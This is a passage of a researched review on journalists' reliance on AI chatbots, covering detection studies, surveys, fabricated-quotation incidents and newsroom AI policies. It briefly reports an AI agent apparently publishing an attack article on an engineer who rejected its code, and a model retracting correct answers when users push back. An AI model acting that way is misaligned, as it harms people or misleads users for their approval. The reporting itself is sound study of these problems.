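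The estimate depends on the detector's accuracy. Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, says it wrongly flags about one news article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly any writers could have used ChatGPT, and the detector flagged five. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles, compared with the roughly 17,000 it did flag.

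A second detector, GPTZero, agreed less often about AI text. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classed 108 as human. If GPTZero was right about all of them, fully AI-generated articles would make up about 4 percent of the total instead of 5. Some of the researchers also work for Pangram Labs, which benefits if people consider its detector reliable.

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also looked for factual errors in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 percent of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 percent of those labelled human. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

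The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because small local papers publish more of the flagged articles and may also have fewer people to check any article. Some flagged text also involved no journalist. One site, the *Argonaut*, turned out to be produced entirely with AI, and its reporters were invented. AI text can also come from a source. In an article that Pangram labelled human, the researchers noticed an AI-generated quotation that someone had probably supplied to the reporter.

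At national newspapers, much of the AI text came from outside the newsroom. Between June and September 2025, the detector Pangram flagged about 4.5 percent of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* as containing AI text, compared with 0.7 percent of their other articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5 percent.

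The researchers also examined about 20,000 articles that ten reporters wrote before and after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before November 2022, but 40 percent of their work from 2025. For the reporter who used AI most, the 2025 figure was 90 percent. The researchers chose these ten because Pangram had already flagged at least three recent articles by each, so they do not represent reporters in general. None of them disclosed using AI, and none replied when the researchers tried to contact them.

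A detector finds AI text but does not measure how carefully anyone checked it. A reporter might have compared every sentence of an AI draft with the documents and changed nothing. A reporter might also have reworded a chatbot's false summary, leaving no detectable AI text in the article.

### Prompts from two local news sites

Conversation logs show what journalists asked chatbots for and what they received. For *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations recorded from people who were given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among 650,000 conversations, they found 78 from two local news sites, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean country. They matched the chatbot's answers to 111 published articles.

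To estimate how much the journalists had changed the drafts, the researchers used a score called ROUGE-L. The score is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the draft and the article, allowing for gaps, divided by the length of the draft. The median was 0.62. In a 300-word draft with that score, 186 words would appear in the same order in the published article. Most of the articles went online the same day or the next.

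Brigham and colleagues conclude that the journalists did little editing. This is a fair description of the wording, but the score does not measure whether they checked the drafts. A journalist who compares a draft with a press release and finds nothing to correct would score 1. Some of the shared words may also have been the journalist's own. In 48 of 182 cases, the journalist gave the chatbot either a draft article or text that the researchers could not identify.

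Some prompts suggest that the journalist had little reporting to check the chatbot's output against. In 33 cases the journalist supplied another outlet's article, and one journalist told the chatbot, "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them". In such cases the writer may never have spoken to anyone in the story, so even a careful comparison with the original article would not reveal that article's errors.

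The study is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have replaced both models, and two small news sites in a collection of volunteers' conversations are not representative of the profession.

### Half a million exchanges with chatbots

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed far more conversations, but from general users. They paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. The conversations came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats. An LLM classified the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be right or wrong.

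In 28.7 percent of these replies, the user visibly questioned the answer. Some checked it, for example by asking for a source, and others challenged it by pointing out an error or offering a correction. In the rest, the user simply carried on, which the researchers call "accepting".

The answers rarely gave users a source they could check. In 31.9 percent, the chatbot invoked an authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high. In a small manual check, only about two thirds of the phrases the software had picked out really invoked an authority, which would lower the share to about 21 percent. The collections may also have lost some links, which would make the second figure too low. The gap is still large, and it matters because access to sources helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment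 by Kim and colleagues.

Biswas and Lin found that users were less likely to be highly sceptical in conversations that began with a writing task. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they picked out the most sceptical tenth, in which users questioned roughly 70 percent or more of the answers. This group included 14 percent of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4 percent of those that began with a search for information, and only 5.2 percent of those that began with a writing task. People who ask for a text may check less than people who ask for a fact, or they may correct the text after copying it out of the chat.

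### What a log leaves out

The "accepting" replies cannot be used to measure deference. Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot how much the council will save by closing two libraries, the chatbot answers £310,000, and the reporter replies, "Now suggest a headline." The reporter may have believed the figure without thinking, but could also have found it in the budget, known it from an earlier story, or decided to check it before publication. The log would be the same in each case. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that some users they counted as accepting may have checked elsewhere.

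They also left out every answer the user did not reply to. A reporter who reads an answer, closes the window and phones the council leaves no reply to classify, and neither does one who copies the answer straight into an article. The data behind the 28.7 percent could therefore be missing both the most careful and the most careless behaviour.

When users visibly doubt an answer, their checking is not always effective. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but is asking the same model that made the claim. Sharma and colleagues found that the model may then retract a correct answer.

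*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a tool that the *New York Times* built to search the Epstein files. Between February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 journalists asked it roughly 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of the resulting reports contributed to published articles. The newspaper told its reporters to treat the tool as fallible, distrust its statistics and verify findings against the cited documents. The number of questions shows that reporters found the tool useful, but it doesn't show how often they followed these instructions.

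### What surveys report

Surveys cover more journalists than any of these studies, but they depend on what people remember and choose to report. The most careful one is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. It found that 56 percent used AI for work at least once a week and 16 percent had never used it for work. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based automation, so not all of this use involved chat models.

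| Task | Used AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Generating ideas | 16% |
| Writing parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Fact-checking, verification or assessing sources | 12% |
| First drafts of articles | 10% |

Using AI for research and fact-checking is riskier than using it for transcription or headline ideas, because the reporter may be relying on the tool to find out what is true. A reporter can check a transcript against the recording, and a bad headline idea does no harm if nobody uses it.

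Journalists were worried about AI even though most of them used it. Some 62 percent saw it as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15 percent as a large or very large opportunity. More than half were extremely concerned about its effect on accuracy. Daily users were almost evenly divided, with 48 percent seeing a large threat and 45 percent a large opportunity, and were much less concerned about ethical problems. Experience may have reassured them, or people with fewer worries may have been more willing to use AI. Journalists who did better on a short test of AI knowledge were more concerned, so knowing more about the technology does not seem to reassure people. The survey did not test whether worried journalists catch more errors, and distrust did not stop the Greek teachers from deferring to harsh AI marks.

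Only 32 percent said that their main news outlet provided AI training. The share was 57 percent at publicly owned outlets and 29 percent at private ones. It was 50 percent at outlets in a large group and 14 percent at independent ones. More training would not necessarily reduce errors, since the Swiss journalists felt more expert after a course on prompts but their accuracy did not improve overall.

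The results also suggest that some use is hidden. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists said they used AI for themselves, but eighth among those they said their outlet used it for. The Reuters Institute suggests that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about their use. An editor who does not know that a reporter's background research came from a chatbot has no particular reason to check it.

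Frequent AI users were more likely than others to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Writing prompts and checking output may be new chores, or people with many dull tasks may turn to AI for help. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

A newer survey comes from Cision, which sells software and services to public relations firms. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026), a comment article presenting the results, reports that 21 percent of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets used no AI tools, down from 33 percent a year earlier. Forty-three percent used AI for research and fact-checking.

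That is well above the British figures for either task, but the two surveys are hard to compare. Cision combined research and fact-checking, and surveyed journalists in many countries more than a year later. Question wording also matters, as the British journalists reported less AI use when asked about it in general than when shown a list of 31 tasks. Cision has a commercial interest in how journalists work with public relations staff, and Abramo uses the results to advise those staff. The article's claim that the story itself "remains firmly in human hands" fits the main uses that journalists reported, but not the thousands of newspaper articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated.

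### How journalists describe their checks

In interviews, journalists mostly describe themselves as cautious. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers at Dutch media organisations between May and August 2023. They use the term "controlled change" to describe how newsrooms were writing guidelines and revising them as the technology changed, testing tools to see where they helped, and discussing what the tools could not do. One editor-in-chief said, "We want to be right, we want to be careful. Fast is second". A technology journalist objected to having AI summarise a 30-page investigation because reading documents critically was a journalist's job.

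Dodds and colleagues argue that scrutiny helps to prevent over-reliance on AI. Their interviews show that participants valued it, but the researchers did not watch them work or count errors. One journalist described giving a tool some links to get a recap of the previous night's events in Ukraine, adding that "it's done fast". The remark was about speed, and the journalist may still have checked every recap.

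For *Uses of Generative AI in the Newsroom*, Cools and Diakopoulos interviewed 15 early adopters in the Netherlands and Denmark, who described 16 uses of generative AI. These journalists relied on intuition to decide what to use it for, but in 2023 nobody had used chat models long enough to have reliable intuitions about them.

Some of the best evidence that non-expert users can be sceptical of AI comes from German local journalists. Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, interviewed 21 of them in the summer of 2025. They had no technical background but an average of 19 years' experience. They used AI for ideas, headlines and summaries, and generally did not trust its answers. Some complained that most AI summaries contained factual errors that took time to fix. One used AI only for a first impression of a subject and then put further questions to people.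 These journalists caught some errors, but they could not tell interviewers about the ones they had missed.

*The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) compares such accounts with what happened in Norway's 2025 election. Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed managers at four large news organisations before and after the vote, as well as five journalists who had worked on the organisations' election quizzes. These quizzes tell voters which party best matches their views, and users completed the public broadcaster NRK's quiz 2.9 million times. The managers trusted their staff to use AI critically, and one said that source criticism should be part of a journalist's "spinal cord".

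Their organisations controlled the most visible uses of AI more strictly than tools that only staff would see. Three had planned election chatbots for the public, and two wanted AI to fact-check live debates, but they dropped these plans, largely because the technology was not accurate enough.

The broadcaster TV2 assigned its quiz to a student intern with little experience of political journalism. She had been trained to judge AI output, and used two AI tools to search party programmes and write summaries. She said, "Whenever something looked wrong to me, I asked follow-up questions", but she did not always check when nothing looked wrong, so she could miss errors that seemed plausible. The quiz had four or five errors, which she blamed on not checking enough or on a problem of definition.

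At NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the study had also planned to use AI extensively. He found errors, some of them serious, and gave up on AI because correcting its output took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had expanded the quiz because it expected AI to save time, so he was left with "an insane amount of work". His case fits the idea that experience makes journalists less likely to defer to AI, but the study covered only five journalists, and the difference could have other causes, including the tools they used.

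A journalist preparing a quiz for the newspaper *Dagbladet* put the same questions to two AI systems and checked the facts wherever their answers disagreed. This would not catch a mistake that both systems made. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that checking what a tool returns also cannot reveal a relevant source it missed. Colleagues reviewed the quiz before publication, but the journalist did not know whether they had used AI.

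Reisjå and Løvlie doubt that "controlled change" fully describes these newsrooms, because AI had partly replaced expertise instead of adding to it. Such expertise helped catch a mistake at TV2, where an AI-generated quiz question about the wealth tax used the phrase "working capital", which opponents use to argue against the tax. The intern did not recognise the slant, but an economics journalist noticed it because they knew the debate and had time to read the quiz.

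## AI errors that news organisations published

A colleague caught the slanted question at TV2, but other newsrooms have learned of AI errors from readers, rival journalists or the people they misquoted. The resulting corrections and statements often give more detail than a survey can about how a particular error was published. Most of the well-documented cases from 2026 involve quotations, which a chat model can make up.

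### A summary printed as a quotation

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article attributed the remark to a speech in March. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief wrote the article, which also ran in print on page A7.

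Poilievre had not said the words attributed to him. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) quotes, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The newspaper did not name the tool. Michelle Cyca of the Canadian magazine *The Walrus* took the note to mean that the bureau chief had asked the tool what Poilievre said.

The summary may have described his views fairly, but he did not say those words. An editor who knew Canadian politics would have had little reason to question the quote, because a party leader might well say that about people who switch parties. Only searching for the exact words in a recording or transcript would have revealed the error. According to the note, the reporter should have done this.

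A reader apparently noticed the error. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* describes a reply that the reader posted under the bureau chief's message on the social network Bluesky on 15 April. The newspaper corrected the article 16 days later, on 1 May, using lines from a speech that Poilievre gave in April.

To outsiders this looks like deference, because the reporter used the tool's output without checking it. But they cannot tell from the note whether the reporter trusted the tool, was short of time or mistook the summary for a transcript.

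### An invented remark about ketchup

In May 2026 the Norwegian news site Nettavisen published an article about new European Union rules on single-use plastic. It attributed a quotation about plastic ketchup sachets to Anja Bakken Riise, a former head of the environmental organisation Framtiden i våre hender ("The Future in Our Hands"). The organisation objected, and the journalist confirmed that the quotation was an "AI-sammensurium", roughly an AI jumble, according to *Nettavisen felt i PFU for KI-generert sitat* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026). Aarli-Grøndalen's article does not describe what the journalist had asked the AI tool to do.

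Nettavisen admitted that its source checking had failed but pointed out that it had removed the quotation on the day it learned of the problem. Norway's press council, the Pressens Faglige Utvalg (PFU), ruled against the site on 28 October 2026 for failing to check its information. The council held that press ethics do not distinguish between content from people and content from AI, and that the error was too serious for a quick correction to make up for it.

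Several other newspapers in the Amedia group, to which Nettavisen belongs, published the invented quotation after Nettavisen had corrected its own article. The PFU criticised the follow-up but did not hold Nettavisen responsible for the other newspapers, because each editor has to correct their own publication. When newspapers in a group share articles, an unchecked sentence can appear in several of them, and a correction has to reach every newspaper that published it.

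### A paraphrase mistaken for a source

The technology site Ars Technica had to retract a whole story that it published on 13 February 2026. The story was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent. The agent had then apparently published an article attacking him. Shambaugh had described the incident on his blog, and Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, wanted to quote the post.

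TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports the explanation Edwards later gave on Bluesky. He was in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to extract word-for-word passages from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool failed because the post mentioned harassment, which conflicted with a content policy. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He put it into the article as a quotation without comparing it with the post.

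In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Harrison Dupré reports Edwards's statement that people wrote the article's text and that the AI tool was meant to list references for an outline. Edwards also said that the colleague who shared the byline had no role in the error. If so, the shared byline did not mean that a second person had checked the quotations.

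Shambaugh found the error himself. Techdirt quotes him as saying that the lines "were not written by me, never existed", and that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Ars Technica took the article down two days after publication. Its editor-in-chief apologised, reviewed recent work and reported finding no further problems. The site later dismissed Edwards and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

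The case only partly fits the definition of deference. Edwards wanted Shambaugh's exact words and had chosen a tool to extract them. He seems to have lost track of which text was Shambaugh's and which was ChatGPT's, so he may never have decided to trust the model. Comparing each quotation with the blog post would have caught the error either way.

Edwards was also a senior AI reporter. The two television journalists who made videos with ReelFramer may have deferred to it because the format was new to them, but quoting a blog post would not have been new to Edwards. By his own account, illness and haste had more to do with his error. Nobody else has described how it happened, and he gave his account while readers were criticising him.

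### Experts and books that did not exist

The Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, which also belongs to Amedia, made more extensive errors in a May 2026 article about whether water treatment or a ban on spraying pesticides was the more economical way to protect drinking water. The article drew on a report by Denmark's economic council and cited three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, *Information*, could not find two of them. The third was a real researcher who had never spoken to *Berlingske*.

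*Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that *Berlingske* found invented quotations, paragraphs and people in an article by one of its journalists. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the journalist had used an internal AI tool in breach of the newspaper's guidelines. The guidelines did not allow AI to write articles and required a journalist to work on whatever the tools produced. *Berlingske* suspended the journalist and hired an outside consultant to review the journalist's other articles.

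An editor at *Berlingske* could have found the problem as *Information* did, by looking up the experts. The tool was *Berlingske*'s own, which may have made its output seem safer than a public chatbot's, though nobody involved has said so. A newsroom that provides an approved tool still has to check how journalists use it.

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer supplement containing AI errors that their own editors had no chance to catch. More than half of the books on its reading list did not exist. Fortune (2025) reports that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted on Facebook that he had used AI for research and had not double-checked the results.

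King Features, a company that sells material to newspapers, had supplied the supplement. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents in the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes the *Sun-Times* as saying that it inserted the section "without review from our editorial team". Very little checking would have been enough to catch the problem, because if half the titles on a list are fake, someone who looks up three at random has about a seven in eight chance of finding at least one of them.

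The *Sun-Times* afterwards required licensed material to meet its own editorial standards and carry a clear label. King Features, which already had a strict policy against creating content with AI, ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The policy did not prevent the error because he did not disclose his use of AI and nobody checked the list.

### A book with five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, received far more editing than a news article does. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes over 15 months. Editors and proofreaders questioned his citations, which number more than 400. The published book still contained 26 faulty quotations.

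Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He writes that early hallucinations were easy to catch because they came with broken links, false document numbers or no source. The false quotations that were published read smoothly. One was attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it.

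A *New York Times* reporter began asking about the quotations five days after publication, in May 2026. Two days later the newspaper ran the story on its front page. Event organisers cancelled appearances. Rosenbaum has since corrected the Swisher quotation for a new edition after confirming it with her.

The case is a useful test of heavy review, but tracked changes mainly record edits to wording, and an editor can make hundreds of them in a chapter without opening a source. If 26 false quotations got through, either nobody checked every quotation against its source or the text changed after the check.

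Rosenbaum's account at least partly supports the second explanation. He writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during the editing. When AI polishes a paragraph, it can change the words inside quotation marks after someone has checked them. Newsrooms face the same risk when someone uses a chatbot to shorten an article that an editor has already approved.

In this account Rosenbaum is defending his own book, so he may give the editing more credit and the tools more blame than an outsider would. He also asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply in the same article, although a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company.

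### More text than editors can check

Some news organisations now use AI to produce text in large quantities. The *Daily Beast* tested it on "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the trial's safeguards, as Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. An editor can quickly check one summary against its source, but a site that publishes many needs someone to check every one.

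Larger organisations have had similar problems. Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025. By the end of March, The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 articles whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. Bloomberg said that its experts evaluated the summaries to improve the model, which is different from approving each one before readers see it.

At Politico, a tool that summarised live events updated its text so quickly that editors could barely keep up, according to MediaPost. Factual and spelling errors appeared on the home page, although the tool was under editorial control. Another Politico tool, which wrote reports, generated false statements. Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, argued that the newsroom's usual standards did not apply to those reports because the tool was "outside the newsroom". Readers who see Politico's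 name on a report may not make that distinction.

In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) counted at least 52 articles on the business site Quartz under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026, and estimated the reporter's daily output at around 20,000 words. The subjects included dog breeds, energy, drug research, the stock market and cybersecurity, and most of the articles were rewrites from other sources.

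A reporter who publishes 52 articles in an eight-hour day has about nine minutes to choose, write, check and publish each one. That may be enough time to compare a short rewrite with the original article, but it leaves almost no time to call anyone or find out whether the original was right. Few reporters know enough about all the subjects covered to spot a plausible mistake. Careful checking by the reporter alone is therefore very unlikely, although the volume does not prove that the articles contain many errors.

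### Deceived editors and broken bans

Many AI incidents in journalism have little to do with deference to chatbots. In one common type, somebody uses AI to deceive an editor. In 2025, Wired, Business Insider and other publications removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist whose stories featured people Press Gazette could not trace. Business Insider eventually removed 38 essays over concerns about their authors.

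The editors in these cases trusted a person who may not have existed. They did not know they were reading a model's output, so they could not have been deferring to it. Wired later acknowledged that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both.

Editors often discovered the frauds through clues unrelated to the writing. Wired became suspicious after an unusual request for payment. The *Mississippi Free Press* removed an opinion column in April 2026 after its author sent an invoice under a different name, and the editor said the column had not seemed unusual. An editor at The Local in Toronto investigated a freelance writer called Victoria Goldiee by calling people she had quoted in earlier articles, and several denied having spoken to her.

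Other writers break a publication's AI rules without necessarily making factual errors. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor, Jo Tarnawsky, in March 2026. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, had already complained publicly that AI wrote much of one article. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve phrasing. Crikey prohibited any use of AI, but its editor admitted that nobody had sent Tarnawsky the guidelines beforehand.

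Tobitt reports no factual errors in Tarnawsky's articles, so the case is evidence of unclear rules and perhaps of undisclosed AI writing, but not of over-reliance. In a later version of the list, Tobitt notes that *The Sydney Morning Herald* also removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI in writing it. Counting such removals as AI errors would make chat models seem less accurate than the evidence shows.

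A *New York Times* book review falls between these categories. The freelance reviewer, Alex Preston, used an AI tool on a draft, and the tool added material from a review in *The Guardian*. Preston did not notice. A reader later pointed out the similarities, and the *New York Times* stopped working with him. A fact-checker looking for false statements might have passed the borrowed passages, because they could have been accurate. Preston did not check what the tool had added, which resembles deference, but the harm was plagiarism.

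### How often newspapers erred before chat models

Newspapers made many mistakes long before journalists had chatbots. Researchers have measured this since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley sent articles from three Minneapolis newspapers to people named in them and asked about errors. Respondents found at least one error in 46 percent of the articles.

Scott Maier and Philip Meyer used the same basic method in a much larger American study. They took 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers, sent each to one of its main sources, and received 3,287 replies. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) later compared the results with 504 replies about articles in five Swiss newspapers. The table shows the percentage of articles in which sources reported each type of error.

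| Error reported by the source | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 48% | 60% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The American figure rises to 61 percent if it includes subjective errors, such as overemphasising one aspect of a story. Stray reproduces the results of Maier's 2005 paper and gives an average of 1.36 errors per article.

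These numbers depend on the sources' own judgement. A politician who regrets a remark may call it a misquotation, and a company may object to a headline that is accurate but unwelcome. An earlier study that Porlezza and colleagues cite found that sources and reporters often disagreed about whether something was an error. About a third of the American sources did not respond, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. Most of the errors were fairly minor, according to Slate.

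Even so, AI cannot fairly be compared with an error-free newsroom, because sources complained of misquotation in about one in five American articles when reporters did their own interviewing and typing. However, a misquoted source has usually spoken to the reporter and is disputing the wording, whereas the researcher in the *Berlingske* article had not given the newspaper an interview.

The older figures also cannot be compared directly with newer ones, because the studies looked for errors in different ways. Russell and colleagues looked for hallucinated claims without inside knowledge of the stories, while Maier asked people who could recognise when they had been misquoted or their names misspelled. The drop from Maier's 48 percent to the 5 percent that Russell and colleagues found for articles labelled human therefore probably does not mean that human journalists have become ten times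 more accurate.

### Errors that never become public cases

People outside the newsroom spotted the errors at the *New York Times*, Nettavisen, Ars Technica and *Berlingske*. Editors catch some AI errors too, but the public rarely hears about them. When an editor removes an invented quotation before publication, there is usually no correction and nothing for Press Gazette to list. One exception is the Toronto magazine *The Grind*, whose editors publicly explained in 2025 that they had delayed an issue after concluding that several commissioned articles were probably AI-generated.

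Published errors can also go unreported. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one in ten sources who noticed an error had told the newspaper. He followed up 1,220 articles that sources considered factually wrong and found published corrections for 23, or just under 2 percent. Complaining made little difference, as newspapers corrected only four of the errors that 130 sources had reported.

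An invented quotation is more likely to come to light than a wrong age, especially when the person misquoted has a public platform, as Shambaugh did with his blog and Poilievre does as leader of a national party. A chat model's false summary of a council report may misquote nobody, and there may be no one with both the knowledge and the motive to complain. Invented quotations are therefore probably overrepresented among the AI errors that become public. In the tests by Hagar and colleagues, unsupported descriptions and opinions stated as fact were more typical.

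Many of the best-known cases were also identified as AI errors because the writer admitted using AI, as Nettavisen's journalist, Edwards and Buscaglia all did. If a reporter keeps quiet, the newspaper may publish an ordinary correction that does not mention a chatbot. Errors may also be wrongly attributed to AI, because a writer who made up a quotation might prefer to blame a tool.

A list of incidents does not show how common errors are, because few news organisations publish the number of articles that their journalists wrote with AI. The technology site CNET is an exception. In a trial that began in November 2022, it used an in-house AI tool to draft 77 short articles about personal finance. Editors outlined the articles, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. After someone pointed out errors in one article, CNET audited them all and issued corrections on 41, or 53 percent.

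That rate is close to the 48 percent of articles in which Maier's sources found factual errors, but comparing the two figures cannot establish whether CNET's tool was better or worse than a reporter. CNET's auditors also flagged vague language and incomplete company names, and its editor-in-chief said only a small number of articles needed substantial correction. The tool is too old to indicate how current models perform. The audit does show that the number of corrections depends heavily on whether a publisher looks for errors. CNET corrected more than half of the articles it examined, while the newspapers in Maier's study, which mostly waited for complaints, corrected about one in fifty of the articles that sources had found to be wrong.

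Stray proposed that newsrooms check a random sample of their published articles. An organisation that publishes 1,000 articles a month could check two a day, or 60 a month. Stray puts the margin of error at about 10 percentage points, although it is closer to 12 if the error rate is near 50%. If the newsroom also recorded which articles involved a chat model, it could compare their error rate with that of the others, though detecting anything but a large difference would take several months of checks.

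## What newsroom policies, press councils and laws require

Several organisations in these cases already had rules on AI. *Berlingske* did not allow AI to write articles, King Features had a policy against creating content with AI, and Crikey prohibited any use of it. Rules like these are useful only if journalists can tell what to do and someone can act when they don't do it. A news organisation enforces its own policy, usually against its own staff. Press councils rule on complaints about publishers, and since August 2026 regulators in the European Union (EU) can fine publishers that neither review nor label certain AI-written text.

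### The wording of newsroom policies

Bloomberg News has a rule against publishing anything without human oversight. Laura Zelenko, its global head of editorial standards, described the rule in *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in Columbia Journalism Review. She added that journalists are responsible for every word they publish and should not use AI to write or edit a story from scratch.

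As Zelenko describes it, the principle does not specify who must oversee the output or what they must check. Oversight is also a weaker requirement than approval. When Bloomberg removed AI summaries from at least 20 articles in early 2025, its experts were already evaluating the summaries to improve the model. This oversight did not stop the faulty summaries from reaching readers.

The *Guardian* requires a senior editor's approval for any significant AI-generated content, as well as human oversight and a specific benefit, according to *Guiding the Way* (de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024). However, the approval concerns whether to use AI, so an editor could give it without comparing the text with any source. The rule also seems to leave out background research. If a reporter asks a chatbot to summarise a council budget and then writes the article unaided, there is no AI-generated content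 to approve, but a false claim about library closures in the summary could still end up in the article.

The American journalism institute Poynter offers newsrooms its 2025 *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* to adapt and show to their readers. The template makes journalists responsible for everything the newsroom publishes, but it commits them only to "strive to verify" the AI-generated content that readers see. It makes an exception for content such as chatbot answers, which a newsroom may publish without reviewing it first. For such content, the newsroom promises clear safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring by the editorial team.

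De-Lima-Santos and colleagues quote two further policies from 2023. The Canadian broadcaster CBC promised that one of its journalists would vet or vouch for everything it published. The USA Today Network made journalists responsible for errors in any AI-generated content they use.

| Policy | Who must review | What they must check | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | A human | Not specified | Not specified for AI errors; plagiarism can lead to dismissal |
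| *Guardian* | A senior editor approves significant AI content | Whether AI brings a specific benefit | Not specified |
| Poynter's template | Journalists, except for tools such as chatbots | Not specified beyond "verify" | Not specified |
| CBC | A CBC journalist | Not specified beyond vetting | Not specified |
| USA Today Network | The journalist who uses the content | Errors and inaccuracies | The journalist must correct the error |

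The table may make the policies look weaker than they are, because it relies on public statements and second-hand accounts. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia University, told CJR that organisations often publish one policy and keep more detailed rules for their staff. Still, none of the statements in the table specifies what a reviewer should compare the text with. A journalist could "vet" an AI-written article by correcting its grammar or by checking every quotation against a recording, but only the second would have caught the invented quotations published in 2026.

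Journalists can be penalised even when a policy lists no penalties. The *Wisconsin State Journal* fired a journalist after AI made up a business, its owner and a quotation in one of her stories, according to an editor at another Wisconsin newsroom. Ars Technica also dismissed its reporter. In both cases, only the writer is known to have been penalised. Rules that make journalists responsible for every word support that outcome, but they do not specify what the editor who approved the story should have done.

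### Answers that nobody reads first

Poynter's exception for chatbots is practical, because editors could not check every answer. Martin Schori, who used to direct AI and innovation at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, told CJR that the paper's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions. Spending one minute on each of seven million answers would take an editor about 117,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work. Readers would also have to wait while their answers were checked.

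According to de-Lima-Santos and colleagues, *Aftonbladet*'s April 2023 guidelines required a human to review all published material. The newspaper may have changed the rule since, or it may not count a chatbot's answer to one reader as published material. Either way, a promise that a human reviews everything can become impossible to keep once an organisation launches a product that writes for each reader separately.

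The safeguards in Poynter's template are weaker than prior review. Verified material does not guarantee accurate answers, and the tools tested by Hagar and colleagues hallucinated even when working from a fixed set of documents. Monitoring can reveal a recurring fault, but only after some readers have seen it. Schori said that *Aftonbladet* had received no emails about the chatbot. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because few people report the errors they notice in newspapers, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is unlikely to notice one.

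In a 2020 policy, Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, replaced checking each piece of content with checking whether the structure of the underlying data was plausible. That suits articles generated from templates but not chat models, which can make errors even when the data are correct.

### What the policies have in common

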